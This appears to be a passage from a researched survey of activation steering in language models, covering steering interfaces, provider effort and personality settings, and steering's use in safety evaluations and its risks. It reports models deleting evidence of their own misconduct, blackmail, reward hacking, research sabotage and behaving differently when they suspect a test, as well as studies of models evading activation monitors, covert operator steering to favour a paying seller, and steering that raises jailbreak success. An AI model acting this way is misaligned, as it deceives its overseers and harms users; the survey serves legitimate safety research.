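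### A slider, a questionnaire and a guess

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues tested three such controls with 14 people from the United States and Canada in *Steerable Chatbots* (2025). All the chatbots ran on Gemma-2-9B. Each participant used all three steered chatbots and one without steering, doing a different task with each. The tasks were choosing a gift (budget or luxury), planning a holiday in Paris (touristy or hipster), finding a restaurant for a date (Asian or American) and planning meals (for children or adults).

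The first version, SELECT, had a slider from −100 to 100 that participants could move at any time. The software rescaled the slider's position to the range in which the model still wrote well. Of the five models that Bo and colleagues examined, three had a range of −30 to 30 and two had a range of −10 to 10. A slider at 50 would therefore mean a strength of 15 on the first three models and 5 on the other two.

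CALIBRATE set the strength before the conversation by showing the participant pairs of replies. The first pair used strengths of −100 and 100. If the participant slightly preferred the second reply, the lower value moved to the midpoint, 0. If they then slightly preferred the first reply of the new pair, the upper value moved to 50. After two or three rounds, the software set the strength to the average of the two values, 25 in this example.

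LEARN inferred the strength from the participant's messages:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + p\big(\text{dissatisfaction} \times \text{direction}\big)$$

Dissatisfaction was 0.75 times the probability that the message was negative plus 0.25 times the probability that it was neutral. Direction was +1 or −1, depending on which of two reference phrases the message resembled more, and $p$ rescaled the result. If $p$ multiplies by 40, a complaint about expensive gifts that scores 0.6 negative and 0.3 neutral lowers the setting by 21. A perfectly neutral question about opening hours also moves the setting by 10, because direction is never zero.

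Participants rated their own preferences before the tasks. The researchers scored each reply by comparing it with two kinds of Yelp reviews, such as those of cheap and expensive places.

| Interface | Correlation of strength with reply | Correlation of reply with stated preference | Setting on the preferred side | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.03 | – | – |
| SELECT | 0.54 | 0.46 | 86% | 6 people |
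| CALIBRATE | 0.04 | 0.59 | 86% | 3 people |
| LEARN | 0.40 | 0.14 | 57% | 5 people |

Bo and colleagues conclude that steered chatbots matched people's preferences better than prompting alone. Only SELECT provides good evidence for this, since its slider affected the replies and the replies fitted the preferences. CALIBRATE's replies fitted best, but they were almost unrelated to the steering strength it had set, so steering is unlikely to be the reason. One participant's calibration ended at 75 on the budget side, and he then kept asking for diamond studs and designer brands. All these correlations are rough because there were only 14 short conversations per interface.

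The ratings are also hard to interpret. SELECT scored about the same as the unsteered chatbot, and only CALIBRATE scored significantly higher, on satisfaction and on how well people expected it to remember their preferences. Each person's favourite beat the unsteered chatbot on every question, but the highest of several noisy ratings tends to beat a single rating even when the chatbots are equally good. Everyone also tried the unsteered chatbot first, which may have affected the comparison.

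The interviews show that no one design won because participants wanted different things. One called feeling in control "extremely important", and another liked setting the slider once and adjusting everything else by conversation. A third objected that the chatbot and its user may understand a word like "luxury" differently, a problem CALIBRATE avoids by showing examples. LEARN displayed its estimate as a percentage. Some participants liked seeing it, one felt judged by it and another ignored it. Several wanted to be able to correct a wrong estimate, but LEARN allowed this only through further messages.

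A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of features, and *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) found that existing tools overwhelmed people with the choice of what to ask and what to adjust. In its user tests, people without technical training got the most value from creating a persona for a particular purpose. The paper's interface therefore has simplified controls and shows replies side by side, so that users can learn what a change does.

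### When a label doesn't predict the effect

Users could not adjust the steering in the best-known public demonstration of feature steering. In May 2024, Anthropic let visitors to its website talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend \$10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) stresses that the company changed the model's internal activations, without using a system prompt or fine-tuning. The demonstration stayed online for 24 hours.

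A bridge is an easy target because anyone can see whether a reply mentions it. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the same model. The researchers tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20 and measured general knowledge with MMLU. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. (These factors are in Anthropic's own units, so they aren't comparable with the slider ranges above.)

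Within this range, some features did what their labels suggest. Turning up "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Others would have misled anyone who relied on the label:

| Feature | What a user might expect | What happened as the factor rose from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Less gender bias | Gender bias scores rose by 10%, and age bias scores by 13% |
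| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Little change on immigration | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |
| A feature about immigration | A large change on immigration | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% |

Automated feature labels are based on the texts in which a feature is active, and those texts don't reliably show how the feature affects what the model writes. Anthropic points out that the labels don't show in which direction a feature changes the output. An operator that named a control after such a label could get the opposite of the effect it wanted.

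In Anthropic's tests, setting the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. But the tests covered just 29 features out of millions, and used only multiple-choice questions. In a small comparison, prompts and features had similar intended and off-target effects, so side effects alone are no reason to prefer a prompt.

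Later work on other models found similar problems. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), feature steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. A method designed for a particular bias looks more promising. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) extracts a direction for gender without labelled data and reports that adjusting the hidden state's component along it reduces gender bias.

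The evidence is weaker that one range of strengths works for every request. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to reproduce the bridge demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B with an Eiffel Tower feature. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its response to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish. A slider with fixed limits would therefore be too weak for the business request or too strong for the question. Anthropic based its range on average accuracy, which can obscure such variation, and Claude 3 Sonnet may also tolerate steering better than a small model does. In the Llama experiment, holding the feature at a fixed value worked better than adding to it, but a plain instruction in the system prompt worked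 better than either.

### What providers offer in 2026

Most controls offered to customers are menus, and the most common one sets effort. Claude's model menu has five effort levels: low, medium, high, extra high and max. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, each model has a recommended level marked "Default", and a change takes effect from the next response. Company administrators can hide levels from some employees and choose the starting level for new chats. The menu doesn't show how an answer would have differed at another level.

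Claude's effort setting affects every token the model generates, including those in reasoning, explanations and calls to outside tools, according to *Effort*, Anthropic's developer documentation. At low effort, the model tends to make fewer tool calls and skip the introduction. The documentation calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so the model may still reason at length about a hard problem at the low setting.

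Earlier Claude models let developers cap thinking tokens, but several newer ones return an error if a request sets a cap. An effort level lets the model use more tokens on harder problems, but it is harder to verify than a cap. The same level can also have different effects on different models. For example, Opus 4.7 follows low and medium settings more strictly than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's advice to users partly makes up for the missing preview. The company suggests running a familiar task at the default level and again one level lower, then comparing the time taken, the completeness of the answer and the amount of correction needed. It lists missed instructions and unfinished work as signs of too little effort. Signs of too much effort include a longer answer that is no better, and a model that reaches the right answer but abandons it after further reasoning.

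As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists effort levels from low to max for GPT-6 Astra and adds "none" for some smaller models, including GPT-6.1 Terra. Developers can't set the temperature, an older control, when these models reason, so they can't set it at all on Astra, which has no "none" level. Google, DeepSeek and xAI offer effort settings under other names. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual for a programming library, lists one command with six levels, which the library translates for each provider.

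Style controls are coarser than the sliders in the research. ChatGPT users can keep the default personality or choose from six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025 they have also been able to adjust warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that each can be set to more, less or default. According to OpenAI, a personality doesn't change the model's abilities or safety rules, and saved memories or instructions in the conversation can override it.

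### What the settings do inside the model

None of these OpenAI or Anthropic pages explains whether a setting works through text, training, an internal change or a combination. OpenAI's instructions for developers contain a clue about effort. Providers store the keys and values for the start of a long prompt so that they don't have to compute them again for every message. OpenAI tells developers who want to change effort during a conversation to leave the original setting alone and add a separate item with the new level, which avoids "rewriting the original prompt prefix". This suggests that the original level is part of the text at the start of the prompt. (An internal signal that acted on the whole prompt would also make the stored values useless, but it wouldn't rewrite anything.)

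The evidence about GPT-5.1, an earlier model, is weaker. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum claims in *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API* that the verbosity setting reaches the model as a line of text with a number (1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high), and describes a similar line for effort. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, although it would resemble the method DeepSeek has published.

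OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* tells developers to describe a personality in the prompt to get an effect "similar to" ChatGPT's personality presets. The presets may work through prompts alone, or OpenAI may also have trained the model on them.

| Setting | Choices | Has the provider disclosed how it works? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 effort | Low to max, with "none" on some models | No, but the caching advice points to text |
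| Claude effort | Low to max | No |
| ChatGPT personality | Default and six others | No |
| ChatGPT warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists | Less, default, more | No |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash effort | Low, high, max | Yes: a line in the system prompt, whose meaning the model learned in training |

An operator can test what a setting does without knowing how it works. The mechanism matters more when a setting such as "Professional" conflicts with the operator's own instructions, because the model can weigh the setting against those instructions if both are text.

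### Why few companies sell internal signals

Goodfire, an interpretability company, sold such controls through its Ember service, which ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Customers could search for features, change their strengths and save the result as a new version of the model. Goodfire removed features linked to harmful content from the menu. The 2025 interface was built on Ember. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), Goodfire argued that a business with ten types of customer could adjust a few features for each type instead of maintaining ten prompts. In February 2026, the company added a notice to that article that it had deprecated both the demonstration and the programming interface, without giving a reason. Ember is therefore unsuitable for new products.

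Neuronpedia, a research platform, lets visitors steer open models in a browser. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* began there. Neither OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 nor Anthropic's pages on effort describe a way to adjust features or add a steering vector.

One obstacle is that customers of a closed model lack white-box access, which is why Bo and colleagues had to leave closed models out of their study. This obstacle can be overcome, since Ember's customers changed features without downloading any weights. But the provider then has to find, name and test the directions, or let customers work with internal numbers that it may prefer to keep private.

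Another difficulty is adding a vector to the shop's tokens alone, because servers process many customers' tokens together and few fast serving programs allow hooks. To save time, a server stacks the tokens' hidden states and multiplies the whole stack by each weight matrix at once. The addition itself takes very little arithmetic. For a hidden state with 8,000 entries, it needs 8,000 additions per token, while a single square weight matrix of that size needs 64 million multiplications.

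Steering can also limit the reuse of stored prompts. If the shop steers the model while it processes the system prompt, the stored keys and values are correct for only one strength, so an 11-position dial could need 11 stored copies of the same prompt. The provider could avoid this by steering only from the last token of the prompt onward, as Zhu and Zhu's prefix method does, because the keys and values for all earlier tokens would then be the same at every setting.

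Maintaining the vectors may be the largest burden. Each vector is built for one model, because another model's hidden states can have a different length and arrange concepts differently. Claude's effort menu covers 11 models as of December 2026, so a formality dial for all of them would need 11 vectors, each with its own range and tests. Anthropic's evaluation covered 29 features at nine strengths, which made 261 versions of a single model, and Anthropic found it too expensive to draw enough samples from each to remove the noise. The instruction "Reply formally" also needs testing on a new model, but it doesn't need to be rebuilt.

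## Developers' use of internal signals, and whether models notice

Anthropic steers its own models during safety tests, though it doesn't sell steering vectors to its customers. In one such test, a model is in charge of a company's files, can find evidence of the model's own misconduct, and has a chance to delete that evidence without the deletion being logged. If the model realises it is being tested and behaves well, the testers learn little about what it would do in a real company.

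Anthropic held back full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime, because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic writes in the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a release), as quoted by Willison, that it doesn't trust the results to represent real situations of that kind. Asking the model to ignore its suspicion would only draw attention to it. Steering lets testers weaken the model's internal representation of a test and run the same scenario again.

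### Sonnet 4.5 with its awareness of tests turned down

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this experiment. The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between two prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said the assistant was being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second said it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers then steered against each direction at every token.

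They counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it took a *misaligned* action, such as deleting the evidence.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
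| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first test, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but it led to misaligned actions for only some of them.

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered against ten randomly chosen autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions. If the researchers ran each feature on all 100 prompts, that is none in about 1,000 responses, which is good evidence that general damage did not cause the misbehavior. The control is weaker for the four prompt-based directions, because Anthropic matched the random features in length to the other autoencoder features, not to those directions.

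Anthropic also ran longer tests in which another model played the user and invented the situation as it went. Steering against at least two of the directions increased several kinds of worrying behaviour more than steering with random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. No setting made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

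An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training, reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's results improved during training partly because it recognised tests and partly because its behaviour actually improved.

A related method amplifies what training changed by exaggerating how Sonnet 4.5's output scores differ from Sonnet 4's. Dong and colleagues' dial for system prompts works the same way, but exaggerates the difference between two prompts. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one scenario it objected to the setup, while the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had raised no suspicion. This suggests that the ordinary model had some awareness, but too little to show in its text.

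### Would the unsteered model do the same?

Steering Sonnet 4.5 is not equivalent to giving it a more convincing scenario. Steering may produce hidden states that no prompt produces, as Mishra and colleagues argue, and it may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case the steered model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason about the misbehavior first. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model to take every available action, or may have made its reasoning worse.

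The directions may also represent more than awareness of being tested. With "Fake or suspicious content" turned down, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that this violated the company's policy. Making a model less suspicious of its surroundings may also make it less wary of bad instructions.

The same problem came up with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that weakening the model's awareness of tests led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way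 would be to steer the model on harmful requests from real users where the unsteered model shows no internal sign of suspecting a test. If it still became more compliant, the steering direction would be suppressing caution in general.

Researchers can also try the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on models trained to act differently under evaluation. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues, reports that steering can make such a model behave as it does in ordinary use, even when the prompt contains a sign of a test. This is the best support so far for Anthropic's method, though behaviour that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to suppress than behaviour that arose by itself.

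Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with three directions derived from pairs of prompts. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, but Anthropic still called it modest. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the later models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

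For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript and a judge model score it. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But these figures don't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism, finding little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour in the Mythos 5.2 card. Steering experiments provide a rough estimate of that effect.

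### Emotion vectors

Awareness of a test is one internal state that changes how a model behaves under pressure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for others in Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion $e$ is

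$$v_e = \bar h_e - \bar h_{\text{all}}$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the average over that emotion's stories and $\bar h_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all the emotions. Finally, they removed from each vector the main directions along which hidden states vary in emotionally neutral text.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, averages over finished text made poor steering vectors, so Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors needed their own test. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud the elderly, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. For half of the activities, they then added an emotion vector at the tokens naming the activity, with a strength of 0.5, or half the average length of a hidden state.

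| Vector added | Change in rating | Chance of winning a comparison that was previously even |
|---|---|---|
| Blissful | +212 | 77% |
| Hostile | −303 | 15% |

Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding an emotion's vector correlated at 0.85 with how closely that emotion had tracked the model's preferences before steering. The vector acted on the words for an activity, so steering may have made the model represent the activity itself as more pleasant or more hostile, rather than changing the model's mood.

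Raising the "desperate" vector also made Claude more likely to engage in two behaviours that safety testers care about: blackmail and *reward hacking* (cheating to get a good score without doing the task). Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns *functional emotions* and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

Anthropic found that amplifying negative emotions in a Mythos model made destructive tool calls less common. A developer who turned those emotions down to make a model safer might therefore get more destructive calls.

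### Correcting a model's character in use

Developers can also use such directions to correct a model while people are talking to it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, extracted directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Subtracting a direction as the model replied weakened the trait, but strong subtraction also lowered scores on general knowledge. They had more success adding the direction during training and leaving it out afterwards. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, training shifted the weights less towards it, and the model kept more of its ability.

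Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, intervene only when the model drifts out of character. They compared hidden states as models played many different roles, and found a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. Long emotional conversations can move a model away from the assistant end. Their remedy, *activation capping*, sets a floor $\tau$ on the component along this direction:

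$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - \hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v$$

Capping with a floor of 2 leaves a state whose component is 2.6 unchanged and raises a component of 0.5 to 2. LiSeCo uses the same rule in reverse, to keep a score below a limit. Capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that use role-play to get round safety training, with little or no loss on tests of ability. The small loss makes sense because most ordinary requests leave the model above the floor. But capping might hinder an operator who wants the model to play a convincing villain in a game.

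### Training a model to detect steering

A test that relies on steering is easier to interpret if the model can't tell that anyone has changed its hidden states. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to detect such changes. They added a vector for a concept, such as London, at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The model had to report whether anyone had injected a concept and, if so, name it. The training examples also included unsteered prompts, random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

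The table shows four of the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the 125 trials with unsteered prompts, though a true false-alarm rate of 2% would still be compatible with that result. But Gemma mistook a random vector for a concept 6% of the time.

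The correct yes-or-no reports, with so few false alarms, are more convincing evidence of detection than naming the concept, because a London vector makes any model more likely to write "London", even one that doesn't detect the vector.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain detection as a matter of signal and noise:

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much hidden states normally vary in each direction. If a vector of length 4 points in a direction where hidden states usually vary by about 1, the ratio at $\alpha = 1$ is 4. If they usually vary by 8 in that direction, the ratio is 0.5, and the same push is hard to tell from ordinary variation. This predicts that detection rises sharply as steering gets stronger, as it did with Gemma, which detected no injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

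Gemma could also detect vectors made by other methods, but only if they pointed in nearly the same direction as those from training. It detected 89% to 96% of vectors from logistic regression and three similar methods, but only 1% of vectors from principal components. A tester could therefore avoid this detector by using principal components, but in Xu and colleagues' comparison, those vectors steered much less well than differences of means.

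Being able to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma and from 24.2% to 28.6% for the smaller Qwen model. Part of the increase is because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering, while the originals wrote nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer.

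The training itself damaged the models. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Halving the trained change brought that score back to 78.1% but lowered detection to 43%.

### Detection without special training

Models that haven't been trained to detect injections sometimes detect them too. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, injected concepts into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa, he reported that the models' detection was unreliable. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on open models and converted the hidden states at each layer into token scores. They found signs of detection inside the models, but the last layers suppressed those signs. A model that answers "no"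 may therefore still carry information about the injection.

McKenzie and colleagues (2026) studied whether models recover from steering as well as whether they detect it. They found that a large Llama model sometimes broke off an irrelevant, steered answer and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Models that haven't been trained to detect steering may therefore have some of the resistance that such training failed to produce.

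These results need strict controls. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* that some earlier evidence of self-knowledge in models disappeared once researchers controlled for simpler explanations.

### Can models control their own hidden states?

A model that could control its hidden states might evade *activation monitors*, classifiers that check those states for signs of deception and other dangers. Baldelli and colleagues tested this with a form of neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. They asked a model to raise or lower a score computed from its hidden states on a sentence, and showed it the new score after every turn.

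When models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But each could move other models' scores by about as much. They had learned from the feedback which sentences scored well, and a model can do that without access to its own hidden states.

The researchers then fixed the sentence, so that only the model's processing of it could change. They compared real scores with random ones and measured

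$$(\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{raise}} - (\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{lower}}$$

Suppose real feedback raises the score by 3 points when the model is told to raise it and by 2 points when the model is told to lower it. The difference is 1 point, so the instruction had some effect, even though the score rose in both cases.

Three of the ten models showed some control after 30 turns. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4, while the other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Eight of the ten were then tested with monitors for deception and five other concepts, on sentences that the monitors flagged. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, of about one point, and it came from raising the score. On average over the monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed. Letting the models reason before each sentence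 had no lasting effect.

This kind of control therefore poses little threat to monitors in open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. Larger models may be better at it, and Baldelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught a model to evade monitors it had never encountered.

### What detection would mean for the safety tests

If a future Claude could detect steering as well as the trained Qwen model does, an injected vector would itself be a sign that the model was in a laboratory, because customers rarely steer Claude. By steering the model, Anthropic would weaken one clue that the scene is a test but add another.

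If models notice steering, that would cast more doubt on good results than on bad ones. When a steered model deletes the evidence, the testers have found behaviour that needs explaining, whether or not the model noticed. When it behaves well, they can't tell whether it would do the same in real use or did so only because it noticed the steering. This would make the zero for Sonnet 4.5 on financial crimes less reassuring.

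There is no sign that this happened with Sonnet 4.5, and the models trained to detect steering had an easier task. They had to detect an added concept, mostly at one token, and the prompt asked about it. Anthropic steers against a direction at every token and doesn't ask the model whether it has noticed. Still, a short round of fine-tuning was enough to teach detection, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that tests based on steering may stay reliable only for a limited time.

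Random vectors could help test whether models notice steering. Anthropic used them to see whether any disturbance makes a model behave worse, but a model that detects steering might behave *better* under a random vector. Sonnet 4.5 couldn't have shown this improvement, because its rate of misaligned actions was already zero. Sonnet 4 could, because its rate was about 11%.

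## Misuse, unintended loss of safety, and safeguards

Anthropic uses access to its models' internals to steer them in safety tests, and the same kind of access can make a model less safe. Anyone with this access can deliberately weaken a model's safeguards, and if the model is open, nobody else can stop them. An operator can secretly steer a model against its users. An engineer who only wants tidier output can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, and there is much better evidence for this accidental weakening than for secret steering by operators.

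### A shopping assistant that favours one seller

Suppose the furniture shop grows into a marketplace, and a seller called Oakline pays it to bring in more sales. The shop runs an open model on its own machines, so it can add a steering vector that makes the assistant favour Oakline.

A customer asks for a sofa for a small flat. Two would suit her, one of them from Oakline, and the assistant has to recommend one. The numbers are invented.

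| | Log-odds of recommending Oakline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| With steering, which adds 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Of 1,000 such customers, about 290 get a different recommendation because of the payment. Nobody could detect this from a single reply, since the Oakline sofa is a reasonable choice that the unsteered assistant would often have recommended too.

The shop could get a similar result by writing "Recommend Oakline where possible" in the system prompt, but an employee or an auditor could read that sentence, and a customer might get the assistant to repeat it. A steering vector contains only numbers, which the shop could store under any name. A customer might ask whether the assistant has instructions to favour a seller. Its input contains none, so it may well answer no and explain its choice by the sofa's washable covers. Models without special training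 do not reliably detect injected vectors. An outside tester who asked for a sofa 100 times might count about 60 recommendations for Oakline, but would find this suspicious only if they knew that the unsteered assistant makes about 31.

Customers notice little even when the bias comes from a prompt. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, people who had noticed a bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows how many of the named books were sponsored, on average, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

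| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Ordinary customers mostly miss a bias introduced through a prompt, so using a steering vector instead would do little more to hide it from them. It would, however, hide the bias from people who might find a prompt, such as staff, auditors and customers who question the assistant.

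Customers can also defend themselves against a bias introduced by a prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token message from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models it tested, although it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. This defence may work less well against a steering vector, which would keep acting on every token after the customer's message. But few hosted services let an operator add a vector, so for now a dishonest shop would find a prompt much easier to use.

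### Harmless aims, weaker refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a developer might reasonably want. One made the model more willing to answer harmless requests, and the other made it write JSON, a data format that software can read. The researchers then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of requests that got a harmful answer. The simulated attackers could only send text and could not control the steering.

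Both vectors worked as intended, but they also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 2% to zero, while its attack success rate on plainly worded harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. With the JSON vector, Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON outputs rose from 61% to 74%, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that repeatedly reworded the requests succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

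The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the measured refusal rate depends on the automatic judge. On a second set of harmful requests, the unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25% of the time according to one judge and 86% according to another. The compliance vector lowered these rates to 11% and 30%, while the JSON vector lowered them by only 2 or 3 points. The third model in the study was Gemma-7B, and all three models date from 2023 or 2024.

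In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. The models received 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two standard attack templates. Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but often raised it by more than 30 points when a template was used. The largest rise was 57 points, and larger Qwen models changed more than smaller ones.

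Some vectors made the models safer, lowering the attack success rate by up to 50 points. One of these steered towards cooperation with other AI systems. Another steered towards opposing LGBTQ rights, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. As with Anthropic's emotion vectors, the name of a trait was a poor guide to how steering towards it would affect safety.

### Why refusals weaken

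Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering moves the hidden states of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses when a harmfulness score $w^{\top}h$ is above a threshold $\theta$. Steering changes the margin above the threshold by $\alpha\, w^{\top}v$:

$$w^{\top}(h + \alpha v) - \theta = (w^{\top}h - \theta) + \alpha\, w^{\top}v$$

In this invented example, steering lowers the margin by 0.7 and an attack template lowers it by 1.

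| Harmful request | Margin | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no steering | 1.5 | Refusal |
| Plain, with steering | 0.8 | Refusal |
| With template, no steering | 0.5 | Refusal |
| With template and steering | −0.2 | Harmful answer |

The two changes cross the threshold only together. This would explain why steering often has little effect on plain requests and a much larger effect under attack.

The direct evidence for the explanation is weak. When Xiong and colleagues plotted hidden states from a late layer, about 60% of the steered harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a dividing line. But the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which distorts distances, and the researchers call the line illustrative.

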